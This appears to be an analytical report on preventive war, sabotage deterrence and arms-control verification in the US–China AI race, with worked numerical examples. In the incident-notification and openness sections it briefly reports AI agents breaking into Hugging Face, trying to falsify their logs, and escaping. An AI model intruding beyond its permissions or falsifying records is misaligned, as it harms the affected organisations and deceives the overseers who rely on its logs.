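Extending Fearon's example of two states dividing $100 shows why they might not avoid war by making a deal. Suppose they divide $100 this year and another $100 next year. War costs each side $20, and whoever wins a war this year takes all $200. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning this year, but only 30 percent next year.

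- If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120.
- If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the full $100 this year. Next year a war would be worth only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = $10 to it, so the rising state has no reason to offer more than $10. The total is $110.

The declining state therefore fights, although both sides would be better off with a deal. The rising state expects only $40 from a war this year. It would gladly give up the first $100 and promise $40 of the second, leaving the declining state with $140 and itself with $60. But once it is strong, nothing stops it from breaking that promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

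Whether the declining state has reason to fight depends heavily on the size and speed of the shift, and also on the cost of war. If its chances would fall only to 50 percent, next year's war would be worth $30 to it, and a peaceful deal could give it up to $130. In this example, war makes sense only if its chances would fall below 40 percent. If war cost each side $60, the declining state would expect only $80 from fighting, and it could do better by accepting the first $100, however weak it was going to be. The losses from a war between nuclear powers could far exceed the value of anything they are arguing about.

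The side that is behind in AI could be the declining state, even if its army and nuclear forces are still strong. The leader could also be the declining state if its rival were catching up fast. The United States was in that position after 1949, when its officials discussed preventive war and rejected it.

### Attacking a programme nobody can see

In the example, both states know that the balance will shift. Usually, though, a government has to guess whether its rival is building a new weapon and how far along it is.

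Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that when a state might be able to hide a build-up, its rival can never be quite sure that none is under way, and may attack a state that has no programme. They apply this to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the United States and its allies went to war over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

A weaker state can't easily escape suspicion by being honest, because a government with something to hide would also deny it. In the months before the 2003 Iraq war, inspectors found no active weapons programmes, but American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them well.

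In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe (2016) model how the risk of war changes over time as one state works on a nuclear weapon and another gets uncertain information about its efforts and progress. While the weapon seems far away, the second state has good reason to wait, because the project may fail and a war would be destructive. The danger is greatest when the second state thinks the weapon is nearly finished. A misleading sign late in a programme can therefore do much more harm than the same sign early on.

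Suppose a rival's secret programme would cost a government $100, and a war to stop the programme would cost it $30 and work 80 percent of the time. Attacking makes sense if the government thinks the probability that the programme exists is above 37.5 percent. In the earlier Bayes example, one ambiguous sign raised a calm government's estimate from 5 to 17 percent and a suspicious one's from 30 to 63 percent. If the same numbers applied here, only the suspicious government would attack.

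### Would a government go to war over AI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or exceed people at a broad range of tasks. They assume, for the sake of argument, that AGI would radically change the balance of power. After working through three scenarios, they judge that the probability of preventive war is still low.

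They also think a leading state trying to keep a monopoly on AGI is more likely to start such a war than a lagging state trying to prevent one. Most discussion of this danger is about the lagging state attacking out of fear.

A state with the only AGI might have new weapons that make an attack seem to involve few losses. A laggard would have to attack a nuclear-armed leader without that advantage, and perhaps without knowing whether AGI was close. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) found that a state with a monopoly is most tempted to attack when the coming shift in power is large, likely and lasting. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end without a war.

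The theory of preventive war suggests that the odds would rise if:

- progress became so fast that a few months could decide the balance of power;
- leaders believed that whoever got AGI first would keep the advantage for good;
- an attack looked likely to stop the rival for years, rather than weeks;
- leaders thought they could avoid nuclear retaliation;
- they expected to have to fight the rival sooner or later anyway.

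Most of these conditions concern what leaders believe. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects five essays on these risks. In one, Fearon gives another reason to doubt that AI could make a disarming strike reliable: nobody could test one in realistic conditions. In another, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do, so a frightened government might attack even if Fearon is right.

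If the leader's models are only months ahead and rivals can copy them cheaply, an attack to preserve the lead wouldn't achieve much for long. That should also reassure a weaker rival, which can expect to catch up without fighting. A lead that kept growing after rivals had tried everything short of fighting would be more dangerous than today's.

### Deterring a breakthrough with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the fear of attack could keep the peace. Its proposal, MAIM, is modelled on the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. The threatened sabotage could start with secretly spoiling a model's training and escalate to physical attacks on data centres.

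Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival would have reason to act whether the project succeeded or failed, because a country that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, and one that kept control might dominate everyone else. They believe sabotage is fairly easy, so MAIM already describes the situation of the leading AI powers. To keep this situation stable, they want governments to agree on clear steps of escalation, build data centres away from cities, and let each other see some of what happens inside.

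Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after a nuclear attack, which is very hard to miss, whereas MAIM requires it to act before its rival succeeds, on whatever evidence it has. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the comparison between the two in a 2025 commentary for RAND, an American research organisation. They doubted that governments could tell when a rival was getting dangerously close to superintelligence, or be confident that an attack would stop the rival.

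The secrecy around companies' internal models in 2026 supports doubts that a rival could read the warning signs. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for more openness about data centres, but a leader that wanted dominance would have the strongest reason to refuse.

Governments might also resort to sabotage on weaker evidence than they would need for war, because sabotage seems cheap. If a cyberattack cost $5 instead of the $30 in the earlier calculation and worked just as often, it would make sense at any probability above about 6 percent. The calm government, with its estimate of 17 percent, would now act too, and would be wrong about five times out of six. But if the sabotage also had a 5 percent chance of leading to a war costing $500, its expected cost would return to $30, and the calm government should leave its rival alone. MAIM's stability therefore depends on how well governments can judge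 how a victim would respond.

The victim of sabotage may not know it was attacked. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model, or nearly eight a day, mostly because of hardware faults. A saboteur could disguise an attack as a failure like these, which might prevent a crisis. But sabotage that nobody notices can't deter anyone, and a nervous company might blame a foreign government for an ordinary fault.

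Stuxnet, computer code that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010, shows that states can sometimes sabotage a programme without starting a war. The United States and Israel reportedly built it. It delayed the Iranian programme but did not end it, and Iran could not do the same to them. A nuclear power with skilled hackers would have more ways to respond.

Sabotage might also become routine instead of remaining a threat. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation gives the most economic growth, but each player does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes worsens the outcome. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that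 both countries share, such as losing control of AI or its spread to others.

MAIM works only if a government sabotages a rival that bids for dominance and leaves alone one that shows restraint. If the government can't tell the two apart, it can't reward restraint, and the situation starts to look like Root's first game.

### Is the period of not knowing the most dangerous?

Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI arrives, when nobody can be sure what anyone else has. Governments might then overestimate a rival and attack, or underestimate it and provoke a war. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be safer because it would shorten this uncertain period. She also thinks that AGI, once it exists, could help governments predict events and understand each other better.

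In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that speed is a danger in itself. He says competition already leads companies to cut corners, and he expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Going faster would leave even less time for safety and security.

The commitment problem is another reason to doubt Kreps's advice. A faster race leaves less time in which someone might misjudge the balance of power, but it also makes the shift in power more sudden, and sudden shifts are the most likely to make preventive war attractive. A slow shift gives the declining side time to adapt or strike a series of small deals.

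Her argument depends on the race being both fast and transparent. Competition usually gives companies more reason to hide their methods, so a faster race may be less transparent. The uncertainty might continue even after someone built AGI, because if the developer kept it secret, rivals would have to guess whether they had already lost.

Kreps's claim that ambiguity causes miscalculation is better supported. In 1983 the United States had no plan to attack, but Soviet officers still had to work out whether Able Archer was just an exercise. They seem to have got it right, but only with good sources and some help from Perroots.

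### Spying, racing, hiding and delegating

A weaker rival can do many things short of attacking. Most of what the Soviet Union did in the early 1980s was costly but defensive, or at least could be:

- It flew more than 36 intelligence flights during Able Archer, significantly more than in earlier exercises, partly to see whether American ships were moving forward.
- It bought 5 to 10 percent more military equipment in 1983 and switched some factories from tractors to tanks, according to Jones and colleagues.
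- It moved nuclear-capable bombers and artillery closer to the front.
- In 1984 it kept its military trucks out of the harvest, apparently for the first time since the Second World War, so that they would be ready for a war.

An American analyst could reasonably have seen the last three as preparations to attack. The analysts who told Reagan that Soviet leaders weren't afraid had to explain these moves another way, and mostly attributed them to long-term plans and propaganda.

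Spying is probably the weaker rival's safest response, since it can replace a frightening guess with knowledge. Stolen information can also help the rival catch up in AI. But the leader may see a break-in at an AI laboratory as theft or as preparation for sabotage, and respond accordingly.

The laggard's obvious alternative to attacking is to develop faster. This raises development risk if the laggard saves time by skipping tests, and it can frighten the leader. But a laggard that expects to catch up has less reason to attack.

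A government can also make its forces and data centres harder to destroy. Mobile launchers, decoys and backup communications protect a nuclear arsenal from a better-informed enemy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a similar approach for the United States, which would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI weapons instead of trying to win the AI race or restrict it. Neither side would need to act in a hurry if each could survive the other's breakthrough.

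Splitting a data centre into small hidden sites would make it safer from sabotage, but rivals couldn't easily count the sites, so the owner would look more like a state with a secret programme.

The most dangerous of these responses would be to let more people, or a machine, launch nuclear weapons. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may give commanders permission in advance to retaliate. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985 and would let a small crew in a bunker order a launch if an attack had killed the country's leaders. Perimeter could have had a calming effect, since leaders who doubted an alarm could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. But each additional person or machine able to launch could do so by mistake, and a crew cut off from Moscow would have had little information.

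### What has China done?

China is the most important weaker rival in AI today, and so far it has mostly tried to catch up and depend less on the United States. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software, according to the state news agency Xinhua. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to spread AI through the economy. The plan's goal is for use of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027.

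China's plan to spread AI through factories and hospitals suggests that its leaders expect the competition to last for decades. A government that thought superintelligence would soon decide the competition would probably put its computing power into reaching it first. If Chinese leaders do expect a long competition, they have little reason to risk a war over an American lead of a few months. However, outsiders can't rule out that they are saying one thing in public and preparing for another.

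China has also used trade to push back. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. In October the Ministry of Commerce announced new controls on exports of rare earths, metals that chipmakers need, with special checks on exports for AI research that might have military uses. In November, after Xi met President Donald Trump, it suspended the new controls for a year. The threat of these controls gave China some power over the American lead without attacking data centres.

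China's military response has mixed display with secrecy. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the army showed land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time, along with drones and uncrewed submarines. Other countries could see that China was able to retaliate, but they learned little about the software that guides those drones.

The American government estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. It also says that China is working towards being able to launch its missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before the attack lands. A larger arsenal would make a disarming strike less likely to work, but launching on warning would leave much less time to recognise a false alarm. AI can't be the main reason for the build-up, because analysts found hundreds of new missile silos under construction in 2021,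 before the current race in AI models began.

China officially presents an American lead as a danger to everyone. In a December 2021 position paper, it called on major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and warned that doing so could lead to miscalculation. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI and said AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A government that is behind has an obvious interest in such limits, but it could also be sincerely worried.

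China has accepted at least one limit on delegating military decisions to AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise covers the most dangerous form of delegation, but neither country can check whether the other is keeping it.

Chinese developers added computing power in 2026 and stayed within months of the American frontier. There is no public evidence that China has sabotaged an American AI project or prepared a preventive attack on one. This is what the theory would predict for a country that is behind but still thinks it can catch up, so it may not show how China would behave if it lost that hope.

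## Would more openness make escalation less likely?

If a weaker rival is dangerous because it has to guess about the stronger side's military AI, the stronger side could reduce the danger by revealing more, but governments rarely do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states may hold back even when they are acting in good faith, because an inspection thorough enough to prove that a state is keeping an agreement may also show the inspectors how to attack it.

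In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can respond by attacking or by arming too. Both would be better off with a deal, which has to meet two requirements:

1. Transparency: monitors must have a high enough chance of catching cheating that cheating doesn't pay.
2. Security: the monitoring must not reveal so much that the other state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

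A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the first requirement works. Suppose a secret programme costs 1, has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in a given year, and would leave the state 60 better off than if it were caught. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The deal is worth 20 to the state, which loses it if the monitors find the programme or if the finished weapon appears. To deter cheating, the chance of losing the deal must be at least 5/20, or 25 percent. Since the weapon has a 10 percent chance of appearing, the monitors have to catch an unfinished programme about 17 percent of the time. If the weapon would leave the state 160 better off, they have to catch an unfinished programme 72 percent of the time. A capability that might be decisive therefore needs much more intrusive monitoring.

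Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But the monitoring state can't credibly promise not to use whatever else it sees.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wanted them as proof that Germany was still weak. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

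The negotiating records may overstate how much the trade-off mattered, because a government that doesn't want a deal can blame the inspections. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the details of verification matter.

### Why a lead makes this harder

Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests that a lead in AI would make both sides warier of inspections, though they don't discuss such a lead. If American inspectors toured a Chinese missile base, the United States could combine what they saw with better sensors and more accurate weapons. The same information is more useful to the side that is better able to strike. If Chinese inspectors toured Anthropic, they would see research methods worth copying, while Americans inspecting a Chinese lab would find less to copy.

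In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. The Soviet Union, which was making its bomber force look larger than it was, dismissed the idea as espionage. The flights would have shown the United States where Soviet bases were and how weak the Soviet Union was.

AI is especially hard to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe asked in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. In their chapter of the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone". Its civilian and military uses often look identical, so inspectors would need close access to tell them apart. Those uses are also deeply integrated, so close access would expose military and economic secrets.

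Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognisable rather than trying to control AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would enforce standards such as watermarks that others can check, or separate hardware for military systems. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets or to earn higher prices from governments. The standards could help a rival identify marked systems, but they wouldn't prove that an army had no unmarked ones. An army also may not want its drones to carry a label that the enemy can read.

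### What each measure would tell a rival

More modest measures are available too, and they reveal quite different things.

| Measure | What a rival would learn | What it still wouldn't know | What it could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | That the sender says an intrusion or malfunction was unintended | Whether that is true | Which safeguards failed |
| Hotline | The other side's explanation, quickly | Whether to believe it | Very little |
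| Notice of tests and exercises | When to expect unusual activity | Whether the exercise hides an attack | Dates when forces are busy |
| Checks on chips and data centres | How declared chips have been used | What happens at undeclared sites | Locations, layout and capacity |
| Evaluators inside companies | What models can do, if the results come out | What armed forces do with the models | Weak safeguards and research methods |

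Incident notification offers the most benefit for what it reveals. If an AI agent breaks into a power company in another country, the victim may already have traces of the intrusion. Telling the victim where the agent came from reveals little more, and could stop it from treating an accident as the start of an attack. A real attacker could also claim the intrusion was an accident, so the sender would need to provide evidence the victim can check, such as logs that match the victim's own. Even logs can be unreliable, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

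A company also has to know about an accident before its government can report it, and OpenAI at first did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

States have been giving each other notice of military exercises for longer. In 1986 the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 other states agreed to give 42 days' notice of exercises in Europe involving at least 13,000 troops, and to invite observers to the larger ones. The rule would not have covered the headquarters rehearsal at the centre of Able Archer, which needed few troops, and an AI exercise might need even fewer. An army could announce the dates of a large cyber test and the networks it would use, but this would not rule out an attack in the same week.

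Advance notice also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a research rocket it launched in January 1995, but the message never got to the radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 25, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and said the next exchange would take place by November. The Chinese government confirmed both points the next day in almost the same words, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows. The two governments also agreed to speed up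 work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

The announcement left out most of what would make the channel useful. It gave no starting date and didn't explain which incidents would count or what the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel.

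Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an agent that gets into websites or other internet resources without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer alerts, but it could miss an agent that entered a military network and damaged nothing, which might frighten the other side more than a hospital shutdown would.

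Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the November exchange to go further. He said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. The agreement covers more than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his Commerce Department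 had issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed.

The summit was separate from the promised AI dialogue. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed November 27 for the dialogue, and on November 24 Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month. There is no confirmed public account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether it took place as planned.

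Even talks about safety can reveal sensitive information. Former American officials argued in July that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They offered this as a reason for Americans to support the talks, but Coe and Vaynman would expect China to say as little as possible in them for the same reason.

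A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before a crisis. Routine calls about small incidents would build that habit, which is another reason for Triolo's lower threshold.

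### Catching a secret training run

Checks on chips would tell a rival about capability, which notices and hotlines do not. One detailed proposal is Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model. It would let governments check that nobody had trained a large model in secret:

1. Governments keep a register of who owns each advanced chip.
2. Now and then, a chip records a fingerprint of the model it is training. This is a short code calculated from the model's weights, and nobody can work backwards from it to the weights.
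3. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the unfinished model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
5. The developer shows which declared training run each fingerprint came from.
6. On computers that both sides trust, the inspectors repeat short stretches of the training and check that they get the next saved copy.

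A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of cheating. If 1 percent of the chips at a site had worked on a secret run and kept its fingerprints, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 percent had, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 chips for the same chance. The method is therefore best at catching large runs, which are probably the ones that matter most.

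Monitoring declared chips could show fairly convincingly that they had done what their owner claimed. It couldn't find undeclared chips, and a good deal of China's computing power comes from smuggled ones. It also wouldn't show a rival what the owner did with a finished model. For example, a developer could openly train a model for hospitals and office work and then give it to the army.

The fingerprints are designed to protect the model and its training data, but inspectors would still learn how many chips a site has, where they are and when they are busy, all of which a saboteur would want to know. The chips would also need special software, which each side might suspect the other of tampering with. After its complaints about Nvidia's H20 chip, China would be unlikely to trust American monitoring software it couldn't examine, and American officials would feel the same about Huawei's software.

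### Does an American audit reassure China?

The United States has recently moved towards more outside scrutiny of its AI companies. On September 12 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

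None of this was designed to inform China, and a domestic audit informs a rival only if the results are shared and the rival believes them. METR's study of Anthropic, which began before Amodei's pledge, was only partly shared, because Anthropic cut much of the key evidence from the published report.

It is harder to get a rival to believe a clean report. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20 percent chance that an American company is hiding a dangerous military project, and that an auditor would clear an honest company 95 percent of the time. If they think the auditor would also clear a guilty company 80 percent of the time, because it can't see classified work or wouldn't dare to publish what it found, a clean report lowers their suspicion only to about 17 percent. If they think the auditor would clear a guilty company just 10 percent of the time, a clean report lowers their suspicion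 to under 3 percent.

In early October, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. That made it no easier for China to trust such audits, since a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether American spies would see the auditors' findings first.

Bad news from a company is more convincing than good news. When OpenAI admits that its agents broke into another company, few people suspect it of making up the story to improve its image. Foreign evaluators would help too, although an American company that let Chinese testers in would be taking the risk described in the trade-off. Chinese developers are behind but more open in this respect, because they already accept some of that risk by publishing models that Americans can test without asking.

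### How openness could make things worse

A rival that sees more may find that it is closer to the leader than it thought. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, this can lead both sides to cut corners on safety. Details of how an agent escaped or how a company trained its model can also help a thief. Karl Mueller's advice on preventing attacks on AI projects, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, includes both concealing facilities to protect them and using transparency to reassure a rival. A government can't do much of one without undermining the other.

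Openness can also reveal a brief opportunity to strike. If an army relied on OpenAI's models to defend its networks, its enemies could use an announcement like that of the company's September pause to time an attack.

Openness can make a preventive attack more or less likely, depending on how suspicious the rival already is. In the last section's example, an attack made sense if the chance that a secret programme existed was above 37.5 percent. A government that puts the chance at 63 percent would attack whether or not there was a programme. With perfect information, it would attack only if there was one, so the chance of an attack would fall from 100 to 63 percent. A government that puts the chance at 30 percent would not attack, but with perfect information it would do so if there was a programme, so the chance of an attack would rise from zero to 30 percent.

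This assumes that the programme is already under way. A state that knows its rival will see everything may decide not to start one, as Debs and Monteiro's work on secret arming implies, which would leave the rival nothing to attack. Inspections agreed before a race begins are therefore safer than those introduced halfway through. The AI race has already begun, but governments could still agree on checks for particular capabilities that nobody has yet built.

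The case for openness is strongest when the rival fears something that isn't true, can check what it is told, and could still retaliate no matter what it revealed in return. The Soviet officers watching Able Archer were in roughly that position, and better information helped. The case for secrecy is stronger when the rival's fear is justified, or when the information would help it copy a capability or choose targets. A side about to gain a decisive advantage can't calm its rival by proving that the advantage is real, and would have to give up some of it or make a promise the rival could enforce.

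Governments can still share some facts while protecting others. An alert about a runaway agent can leave out how the company trained it, and a chip inspection can count large training runs without exposing a missile base. Coe and Vaynman found that the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where they thought the risk was mild. Vaynman also argues that changes of leadership or social unrest at home can open the way to arms control between enemies, as described in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). Trump rejected AI guardrails in September, but he announced joint ones with China in November, after a series of technology outages at home had led him to replace his cyber director.
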